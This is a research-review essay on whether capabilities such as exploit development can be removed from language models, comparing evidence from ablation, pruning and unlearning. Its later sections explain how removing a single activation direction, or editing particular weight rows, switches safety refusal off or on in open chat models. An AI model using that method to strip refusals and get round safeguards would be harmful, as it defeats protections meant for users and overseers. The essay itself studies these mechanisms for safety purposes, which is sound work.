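Direct evidence shows that removing a capability does more damage to others when they are entangled. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia data, but varied how strongly the training method separated biology from other subjects. They then removed biology from each model with three unlearning methods. For the same amount of forgetting, two methods did about four times as much damage to other subjects in the most entangled model as in the most separated models. The third did about 1.3 times as much, with overlapping margins of error. The training method may have changed other things about the models too, but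 the effect is in the direction expected if entanglement increases the damage. Biology is mostly a body of knowledge, though, and a composite skill could be harder to separate.

### Removing only the combining step

The obvious way to remove a composite skill but keep its parts is to target whatever combines them. Suppose a network computes its atomic parities in the first layer and combines them in the second. Ablating the neurons that combine them should stop the network from computing the composite task, and it should still perform the atomic subtasks as long as their answers reach the output by another route.

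Even if a network can no longer combine its skills, a user can combine their outputs. In the parity task, the user turns on the control bits one at a time, writes down the four answers and counts the ones. With a language model, a person or another program could ask for the parts of an exploit separately and assemble them. Assembling an exploit is harder than counting ones, but removing the composite skill protects only to the extent that combining the parts is difficult.

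The combining step may also take little training to relearn. With the atomic parities intact, the network only has to learn the parity of four bits it already computes, while a new network would have to find 16 positions among 64. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found a similar effect in chess. They trained small models on chess games but left out training on predicting the move when the king was in check. When they later added that training, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase without the new data. A scrambled version of the rule, just as hard to learn from scratch, took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one. The models had therefore learned something specific about answering check from the rest of their training.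 A removed skill might behave differently, because these models had never been trained on the skill before.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies a case closer to a missing combining step, in which language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had learned pairs of skills but failed to chain them. The repair changed only 20 rows of the embedding table and included rehearsal of the skill being edited. With at most 64 examples of the combination, 72 of 81 pairs reached at least 90% accuracy.

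Relearning isn't always this easy. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could solve individual algebra problems but had never seen them chained together. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, did not improve the model's performance on chains of three to five problems, but it worked well when earlier training had included some two-part chains. Reinforcement learning probably has too little to reward when a model never succeeds. The paper notes that another study found the opposite. In any case, someone with worked examples could train the model on them directly.

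If exploit development shares all of its parameters with other skills, it has no combining step of its own to remove. A network that learned the composite skill directly, as many did in the experiments of Minniti and colleagues, may not have a separate combining step either.

### How far the toy task can be trusted

Parity is an extreme case because, unlike most skills, it gives no partial credit. For other skills, a nearly correct program usually contains a lot that is useful to learn from. The contrast between 27 networks and none therefore probably exaggerates how much ordinary skills depend on learning their parts first. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

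Real language models follow the same order less consistently. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned simple tasks and combinations of them during training, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then capitalizing it all. The combination emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. For arithmetic, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers learn some subskills in parallel, and that these can interfere with each other. These results don't show that a model uses the parts when it performs the combination.

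The entanglement result is more relevant to large models, because it appeared even between skills that could benefit very little from sharing, and a language model's skills overlap far more. But the amount of entanglement in these small networks is a poor guide to the amount in a large one, which has more skills to store and more capacity to store them. Michaud and colleagues also pruned neurons by a simple ranking, so they can't rule out that a more sophisticated method would have separated the two trees.

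## What ablation shows in trained language models

Researchers know the parts of the parity task more exactly than the parts of a large language model's skills, and the evidence on how those skills are arranged seems contradictory. In some experiments, different kinds of reasoning used different neurons, but in others it hardly mattered which neurons the researchers deleted.

In an early search for neurons that carry a skill, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, studied RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words. They kept its weights fixed and trained a few extra input vectors for each of seven simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They then looked for neurons whose activations on those vectors predicted the right label. On two sentiment tasks, the best single neuron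 was right about 92% of the time, as often as the whole model. Adding noise to a task's top neurons hurt performance on that task more than adding noise to random neurons, and noise in the top neurons for similar tasks hurt it more than noise in those for different tasks.

That last finding has held up well. But these tasks only require choosing between a few labels, and a single number can represent that choice. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to finer skills in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. One neuron's activity correlated with whether the last digit alone was enough to answer a multiplication question. The paper measured only correlations, though, and a neuron's activity can correlate with a skill without contributing to it.

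### Separation between broad domains

The best evidence for separation comes from Han and colleagues, who compared 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They divided the tasks into four domains, each of which corresponds to a known network in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They compared the tasks' lists of top neurons (the highest-scoring 0.1%) and measured how much ablating each task's top neurons reduced performance on the other tasks.

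The lists of top neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For lists of equal length, that means two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. The contrast was sharper under ablation, which lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Language was the most separate domain, since ablating its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on reasoning tasks. Social reasoning was the least clear case, with drops of 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

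Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which might explain the overlap. To check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically, first by shared neurons and then by prompt similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains, grouping by neurons scored 0.78 and grouping by the best measure of text similarity scored 0.39. They also tested GPT-2, an old and much weaker model that can do the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Grouping by its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. So the finer divisions seem to depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

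These controls don't cover the answers, which are numbers in all the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks. The attribution scores come from the last token before the answer, so neurons that help produce numbers could make arithmetic and code look more alike than they are.

A bigger problem for removal is that the formal reasoning domain includes arithmetic, logic and code. The study is good evidence that someone could damage a model's coding without damaging its grammar, but not that they could damage one coding skill without damaging another. Formal reasoning also had the largest within-domain damage, at 32.0 points. Because Han and colleagues wanted to compare domains, they left out the effect of ablating a task's neurons on that same task. Testing whether one skill can be removed selectively would require comparing that effect with the damage to related skills.

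### Sharing within arithmetic and code

Studies within a single domain find a lot of shared circuitry. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Accuracy varied with the format. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in Python and 65% in words. The models could have a separate arithmetic circuit for each format, or they could use the same circuit for all three with varying success.

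Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers for each of the three formats and selected those near the top of all three lists. Ablating these shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' arithmetic, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers also kept the shared neurons and set every other neuron in the later MLPs to its average value. With lists of 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the models then added and subtracted almost as well as the full models. The attention heads and the earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only in combination with those components.

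Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

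This shows that the formats share late-layer neurons that determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share the whole calculation. Both runs have the same correct answer, and most of the study's labels for the shared addition neurons describe the result, such as its range or digits. So the transfer may work partly by copying in an answer that the successful run had already computed.

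The three lists overlapped most at 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap fell as the lists grew longer. Every format therefore shares a small core of neurons, and lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

Programming languages show a similar mixture. According to *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), fewer than 0.7% of neurons specialize in any one programming language, and fewer than 0.9% matter for all of them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 35% to 49% on code generation in the five languages tested, and ablating the shared neurons reduced every score to zero. But ablating the same number of random neurons also eliminated 54% to 77% of the model's performance, so much of the loss was probably general damage. Ablating the neurons for a single language often harmed related languages too.

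*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports somewhat cleaner separation. Switching off the neurons specific to one language usually made the model worse at predicting that language and hardly affected the others. But for some languages the method found no such neurons, and in CodeLlama 7B the languages seemed to share most of their neurons. The study suggests this may be because CodeLlama's later training consisted mainly of code. If so, models that are better at programming might also be harder to separate by language.

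### Pruning a model for Python

Michaud and colleagues instead tried to keep one skill and delete the rest. They scored the neurons and residual stream dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B by how much each mattered for predicting the text of Python files. They deleted the lowest-scoring ones from one copy of the model and the same number at random from another, then trained both copies further on Python.

If the model had a separate group of Python neurons, pruning by score should have had a lasting advantage over random pruning, which would destroy much of that group. Pruning by score did better at first, but the advantage didn't last. In one comparison, two copies of the model each lost 50% of their neurons and 20% of their residual stream dimensions, one by score and the other at random. After 5,365 steps of further training, the copy pruned by score had returned to the original model's loss of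 about 1.3 nats (a unit of prediction error), and the copy pruned at random had a loss of 1.301.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that the features relevant to Python don't seem to be localized in a set of Python neurons, or at least not in one that attribution scores can identify. The qualification matters because the scores were nearly useless for residual stream dimensions, where the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and measured effects was 0.05, compared with 0.80 for neurons.

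Further training also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model can relearn what it has lost. But pruning the model and retraining it took much less data than training a new model of the same size to the same loss, so much of what the original model had learned about Python seems to have survived the pruning.

Predicting Python files probably uses most of what a model can do, because the files contain English comments, names, numbers and programs on many subjects. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unclear whether pruning removed their other skills.

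### Separating calculation from reasoning

A skill might be easier to isolate in the weights than in whole neurons. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divided weight matrices into components by how widely the model uses each one.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in some direction. Suppose a generally useful direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 100 texts, so its average is 1. Another direction matters only for reciting one memorized text. Its curvature is 50 on that text and 0 on the other 99, so its average is only 0.5, even though reciting that text depends heavily on it. A low average curvature can therefore indicate that a direction has a narrow use.

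To apply this idea, Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple components:

*W* = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>T</sup>

average curvature of component (*i*, *j*) ≈ λ<sub>*i*</sub>μ<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is a direction in the matrix's input, *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is a direction in its output, and *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of the connection between them. The number μ<sub>*j*</sub> is the average squared activation along the input direction, and λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the average squared gradient along the output direction. A component has high curvature if its input is often active and the loss is often sensitive to its output.

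They edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly available model. In two of the MLP matrices in each layer, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the others. The effect varied greatly between kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
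| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

One example shows how specific the damage could be. On a word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned in exactly the same words as the original and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. It then added these to get 220 instead of 260.

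The model failed at word problems here because it failed at one of the component skills, though it could still plan the solutions. But the ablation weakened that component skill wherever the model used it. Accuracy at counting objects, for instance, dropped from 62% to 40%. Disabling exploit development in this way would require finding a component skill that it depends on and ordinary programming doesn't.

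Specialist knowledge is the most plausible candidate for removal, and the results for factual questions suggest what removing it might do. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the edit reduced accuracy from 78% to 65% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76% to 72% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. Accuracy also fell much more for rare kinds of facts than for common ones. Specialist knowledge may therefore be relatively easy to damage, but supplying a relevant text could restore most of the lost accuracy.

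The model's score on computer science questions stayed at about 26% while its score on math questions fell from 23% to 16%. This is encouraging for separating technical skills, but the questions come from a multiple-choice exam and don't test whether the model can write programs. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim to have fully removed memorized text, and expect it would tend to resurface after further training. They are unsure why arithmetic is so fragile. It may depend on memorized sums, or on precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

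### Reconciling the results

The similarity of the skills being compared is the most important variable, and it explains much of the apparent conflict over whether skills are separate or shared. Grammar and physical reasoning share few of their top neurons, while the same sum written in symbols and in Python depends on a shared core. Related programming languages seem to fall in between.

The overlap between tasks also seems to differ between models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) compares the top 0.5% of neurons for seven tasks, including legal and mathematical ones. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared across tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, one task had almost no overlap with the others. After neurons selected for all seven tasks were excluded, some of the remaining neurons were specific to a task.

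The length of the lists also matters. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with four cutoffs. The overlap figures in the following table are averages over six models, and the accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-32B, with equal weight for each domain.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within a domain (points) | Accuracy lost across domains (points) |
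|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Ablation does about 13 times as much damage within a domain as across domains at the strictest cutoff, but less than three times as much at the loosest. The neurons at the top of the list are the most specialized, so a study limited to them will find the most separation. Even among these neurons, the overlap between tasks in different domains is 3.0%, far more than the roughly 0.05% expected from two random selections of 0.1% of all neurons. Some of that gap arises because the top neurons for reasoning cluster in the same layers.

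A short list of neurons can also exaggerate separation within a domain. Two coding tasks might both depend on a neuron that ranks just above the cutoff for one task and just below it for the other, and the comparison would count that neuron as unshared. Scores from paired prompts also miss processing that the tasks share, such as reading the code. Han and colleagues scored only MLP neurons at the last token, so their lists leave out the attention heads and everything the neurons do earlier in the prompt.

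Neurons may be too coarse a unit for locating capabilities. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and logic share many neurons, while Merullo and colleagues damaged arithmetic and left logic intact. Both findings can be right if the two skills use the same neurons but along different directions, as Saha and colleagues observed in small recurrent networks.

The findings also conflict because damaging a skill is different from removing it. Han and colleagues measured accuracy while the neurons had misleading values, whereas Michaud and colleagues measured what remained after deletion and retraining. A model can score badly on the first kind of test even if the skill is easy to recover. Accuracy on formal reasoning fell far less when Han and colleagues set the same neurons to zero or to their average values, so the rest of the network could evidently do most of the reasoning without them.

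Such redundancy would also help explain the Python result. If many neurons each contribute a little to predicting code, and several can do roughly the same job, a random half of them will keep enough of the ability for training to restore the rest. But pruning by score worked better until the models had trained for a while, so the quick recovery doesn't mean that neurons are interchangeable from the start.

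A total collapse in accuracy can be equally misleading. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a text model trained for math with a related model that also takes images. The two shared 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons that were active in either during reasoning. Deactivating the shared neurons reduced accuracy on MathVista, a test of math with images, to 0.0 in three models that take images. Deactivating random neurons did much less harm, so the shared neurons clearly matter. But MathVista includes multiple-choice questions, where guessing would earn some points, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers, which is a much broader failure than losing the ability to do math.

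### What this predicts for a narrow coding skill

Exploit development is very close to ordinary programming, so these results suggest that the two share most of their important components. Ablating the top neurons for exploit development would probably leave a model's grammar and social reasoning almost intact but noticeably harm its debugging and code reading. A test whose retain set covered only general knowledge and conversation could therefore make the removal look much more selective than it was.

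Exploit development probably also has a private part. Most of a task's top neurons are not shared with other tasks in the same domain, even allowing for the effects of the cutoff, and some neurons specialize in a single programming language. If the private part of exploit development is largely specialist knowledge, deleting it would do little harm to programming, but the deletion might be easy to undo.

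Deleting more neurons should make the skill harder to recover, but it would also remove more of the components that the skill shares with others. Proud and Fram's attempt to remove Perl is consistent with this, since it often damaged Bash too much.

The prediction is uncertain because none of these experiments compared two long, open-ended coding skills. The code tasks in the 46-task study mostly involve predicting what a short function returns, which is very different from finding a flaw in a large program and working out how to exploit it. Longer tasks might use more private components, for instance to choose between strategies, or they might rely even more on general planning.

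A direct test would use targeted and random ablations that disable exploit development equally well, then compare how well the model still fixes bugs in similar programs. Evidence that the two abilities can be separated would be more convincing if exploit development stayed weak after further training on ordinary code.

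## How refusal is represented, and how far one direction explains it

In many chat models, researchers can switch refusal on or off by changing the activations along one direction, even though it seems to take a lot of judgment to understand a request, recognize the harm and find a way to decline. By contrast, the pruning experiments revealed no small set of neurons responsible for Python.

### A direction from two averages

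Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream while each model processed harmful requests and harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

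Researchers call this a difference-in-means direction. In an invented example with a two-dimensional stream, two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). Two harmless requests produce (1, 3) and (3, 3), which average (2, 3). The difference between the averages is (4, 0), so the direction lies along the first dimension. The second dimension might represent the topic, which varies between requests but has the same average in both groups, so it cancels out.

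A direction like this could reflect a difference between the two groups of requests without affecting what the model does, so Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of removing and adding it. Removing the activations' component along the direction tended to stop the models from refusing, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. In these tests, the direction was therefore both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

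Removing the difference-in-means direction also had little effect on most benchmarks except TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured a drop from 61.1 to 52.8 in Gemma 2 9B. Removing a direction they trained with a penalty for side effects lowered the score only to 56.7, so the difference in means probably picks up something besides refusal.

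It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues presented their result as an existence proof and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the directions for refusal and for the harmfulness of a request differ in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. Their cosine similarity was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

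People often treat the 2024 result as support for three different claims:

- One direction is enough to change whether a model refuses.
- That direction is all there is to refusal.
- The model stores refusal in one place.

Arditi and colleagues' experiments directly support only the claim that one direction is enough. The other two claims could be false even if all the experimental results are correct.

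### Whether one direction is enough

If refusal depended on several directions, steering along more of them should control it better. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, using up to five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction gave nearly all the control that five did. They also calculated directions in three ways and got distinct directions that worked about equally well, so the single direction doesn't have to be a particular one.

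By contrast, even five directions didn't reliably control refusals that had nothing to do with safety. In one example, the prompt told the model to decline every request and then asked it to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Some of the contrast may come from the method, because Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from harmful and harmless requests, and the general ones from refusing and compliant answers.

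The compact representation also appears outside transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines Falcon-Mamba, a language model with no attention heads, and reports that a single rotation maps the refusal representation from a transformer's activation space into Falcon-Mamba's, where it still controls refusal. A rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of adjustable numbers, so a good match between the two spaces would mean little if the mapped representation didn't also control refusal.

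Within one model, the refusal direction can depend on the language of the request. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that the direction for Belarusian closely matches the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differ substantially from it. At the layer used for the comparison, the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles. But the refusal signal for Bashkir peaks much later in the network, so comparing the directions at one layer may exaggerate the difference.

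Models also differ in how much removing the refusal direction affects other abilities. Reblitz-Richardson asked three models for moral judgments on 48 scenarios, before and after removing the direction. In OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy changed no more than it did after removing random directions of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions caused almost no change. The drop was only seven scenarios, but accuracy had already begun to fall when the direction was half removed, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

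In the same Llama model, Reblitz-Richardson found that the direction accounted for only part of refusal, whereas Wang and colleagues found one direction sufficient. The result evidently depends somewhat on the requests and the intervention. Still, the claim that one direction is enough holds up well for safety refusals in ordinary chat models.

### Refusal cones

The claim that the difference-in-means direction fully explains refusal has held up much less well. Wollschläger and colleagues used training, rather than averaged activations, to search for directions that control refusal. Adding a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing answers to harmless requests.

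They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. Each region is a cone, built from *n* directions *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>*n*</sub> at right angles to each other:

*r* = λ<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>*n*</sub>*b*<sub>*n*</sub>, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of the plane, and in three it is the corner between three perpendicular axes. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, but the decline was smaller in larger models. This may be because larger models have more room for such directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter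 version.

A cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose only one direction mattered and it ran through the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Each of the cone's five perpendicular directions would have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with that direction. Adding enough of any of the five would cause refusal, but removing one would leave four fifths of the signal in place. The effects of removing directions are therefore better evidence for several mechanisms than the effects of adding them.

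Wollschläger and colleagues also tested for independence more strictly than by orthogonality, because they observed that a change along one direction can become a change along an orthogonal one in later layers. They call two directions representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this standard and still influenced refusal, although each new one tended to have less influence than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

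These directions might still be artifacts of the search if ordinary inputs never produced activations along them. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that changes to the prompt's text could alter how strongly the activations expressed one of the directions. However, they trained every direction toward the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. The search was therefore aimed at other ways of producing the same behavior, and it may have missed mechanisms that produce different kinds of refusal.

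### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may decline a request because it is harmful, but also because it is incomplete, asks for something the model can't do, or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In their main comparison, which used Gemma-2-9B, cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety and content policy resembled each other more than they resembled those for incomplete requests or missing abilities.

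When strengthened, however, these directions behaved much like a single control. The test set contained harmless requests and requests that the model should refuse, and the unmodified model refused half of each. Strengthening any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both. Differences between directions are hard to detect when a model refuses nearly everything, but weaker settings gave a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. Results were less uniform in two other models. In Qwen-7B, strengthening the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates essentially unchanged, at about half.

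The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Some led it to stress that it wasn't human, others to express confusion briefly, and others to mention harm or the law.

Cosines of about 0.5 can explain how different directions act as one control. If all 11 directions had a cosine of exactly 0.5 with each other, each would have a cosine of about 0.74 with their average, so strengthening any of them would also strengthen the part they share. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have cosines near zero.

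Removing the safety direction mostly stopped the models from making safety refusals, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories affected refusal much more broadly. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, and found a small core shared by many categories and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. It is uncertain what the core represents, because the language model that wrote the feature descriptions described several of the shared features in terms of harm for one dataset and in terms of a model's abilities for another.

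*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to ignorance with refusals for safety. It uses closely matched pairs of requests, such as one for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and one for the number of a real private person. Each request also has a nearly identical version that the model should answer. With 213 such sets and six models, the cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than the typical figure in the 11-category study, partly because Son and colleagues report the layer where the similarity is greatest.

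They also report that each direction has a cosine of 0.92 to 0.95 with the line midway between the two. This follows mathematically from the first figure, so it isn't additional evidence of a large shared part. Even two directions at right angles would each have a cosine of 0.71 with the line midway between them.

Their transfer test is more informative. A classifier trained on activations to recognize safety refusals also recognized refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals from ignorance recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues propose that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the reason.

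*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) favors a less unified account of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Strengthening one set of features made the model respond to ordinary requests with safety language, and strengthening another made it deflect by talking about itself. The model could have two refusal circuits, or two detectors that feed a shared one. The paper favors two circuits because the effects were most distinct well before the end of the network, although they partly mixed in later layers. It doesn't compare the same kinds of refusal as the study by Son and colleagues, so both accounts could be right.

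One direction captures much of what the different kinds of refusal have in common, so it is very effective but misses part of refusal's structure.

### A shared direction with many sources

A strong signal along a direction can be the sum of small contributions from many attention heads and MLPs, so a direction need not correspond to a single place in the network.

Reblitz-Richardson traced these contributions in OLMo-3-7B, where removing one direction does stop refusal. The most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of the refusal-specific contribution from heads, the top ten accounted for 45%, and it took 67 to reach 80%. The MLPs contributed 38% of the total signal at the point where refusal is determined. Refusal in this model therefore depends on one direction in the activations, but many components contribute to that direction.

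Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found further evidence of redundancy. They treated each row of a weight matrix as a neuron and used two scoring methods to find rows that push a model to comply with harmful requests more than with matched harmless ones. Setting the highest-scoring rows to zero made the model refuse more.

Unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 49% of the harmful requests in any category. For hate and crime, editing the rows chosen by either method raised the refusal rate to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused no more than 8% of the matched harmless requests. The two methods' lists shared only about 6% to 11% of their rows (a Jaccard index of 3% to 6%).

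The choice of rows within each layer mattered, even though two nearly disjoint sets can each be sufficient. In a separate check of one method, the rows it selected produced refusal rates of 81% for hate and 93% for crime, while the same number of random rows from the same layers produced 27% and 26%.

Eswar and colleagues don't claim that any of these rows are necessary for refusal. The edit deletes components that favor compliance, so it shows many ways to make the model more likely to refuse, but less about which components normally cause refusal. The refusal tests also didn't separate the few shared rows from the rest, so the shared ones could matter more than their number suggests. The edits weren't very precise either. Those for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school math problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, and raised the refusal rate on a harder set of harmless requests from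 30% to between 57% and 88%.

The best rows also depended on the kind of harm. In Qwen3-8B, the lists for hate and crime had a Jaccard index of 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests had 0.287. The index between a list from the first pair and one from the second was at most 0.13. This variation and the many heads in OLMo-3 make it very unlikely that these models store refusal in one place.

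### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before it begins its answer, but a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought and could decide anywhere in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this in four models with 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers to the same request varied less within a chain than between chains. The variation should have been equal if the models had decided before they started reasoning, so the chain of thought affects the decision.

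On requests where the chain of thought determined whether the model refused, the first sentence often settled the outcome for a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was usually settled more gradually. These requests were a small selection, and the models refused many others every time.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also calculated difference-in-means directions for these models. The directions influenced refusal in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Removing them typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value. The refusal direction in these models seems to overlap more with directions that matter for general ability.

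In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) conclude that the activations and the written chain of thought of the DeepSeek-trained Llama model jointly encode refusal. They found that changing the activations had less effect on refusal when the original chain of thought stayed in place. Even a perfectly accurate description of the activations at one moment would therefore be an incomplete account of refusal.

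In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that accounted for refusal. Two of the three candidates had little or no effect on refusals of new requests, and the third stopped refusals mainly by making the text incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson could make the model refuse harmless requests by inserting reasoning that portrayed them as harmful, which worked for all seven requests.

So the claim that one direction is enough doesn't extend reliably to reasoning models, though reasoning itself may not be the cause. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety policies during training, but it also has a different architecture from most of the chat models in these studies. The DeepSeek-trained Llama model had no documented safety training of its own after the imitation stage. A fairer test would train two copies of one model on the same safety data, only one with a chain of thought,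 and compare how many directions it takes to explain refusal in each.

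## Why refusal can be compact while capabilities are spread out

Removing one direction stops most safety refusals in ordinary chat models, but a model that had lost half its neurons at random could still regain its Python ability with further training. There are at least four possible reasons for this difference. Refusal may be simpler to compute, its training may be unusually repetitive, it may be a small late addition to a nearly finished model, or researchers may be comparing the signal that triggers refusal with the parts of the network that carry out a capability. Several of these could be true at once, and they have different implications for whether a capability such as exploit development could be as easy to remove as refusal.

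### A choice between two outcomes

A model that receives a harmful request mostly has to choose between refusing and answering, and a single number can represent that choice. Writing a program takes hundreds of choices, each among tens of thousands of possible tokens. A single direction in the model's activations gives only one number per token of text, which is far too little to specify what the program should do.

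Other two-way choices also look compact, as the quote-closing circuit and RoBERTa's sentiment neurons showed.

Safety training also seems to act mostly where the model chooses whether to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of the response. Reblitz-Richardson found that in four models, activations at the last token before the response vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at tokens inside the request in the three models with a reported comparison. This bottleneck isn't specific to refusal, since every response starts from that token. But a refusal is more or less settled by then, while a program continues for hundreds of tokens.

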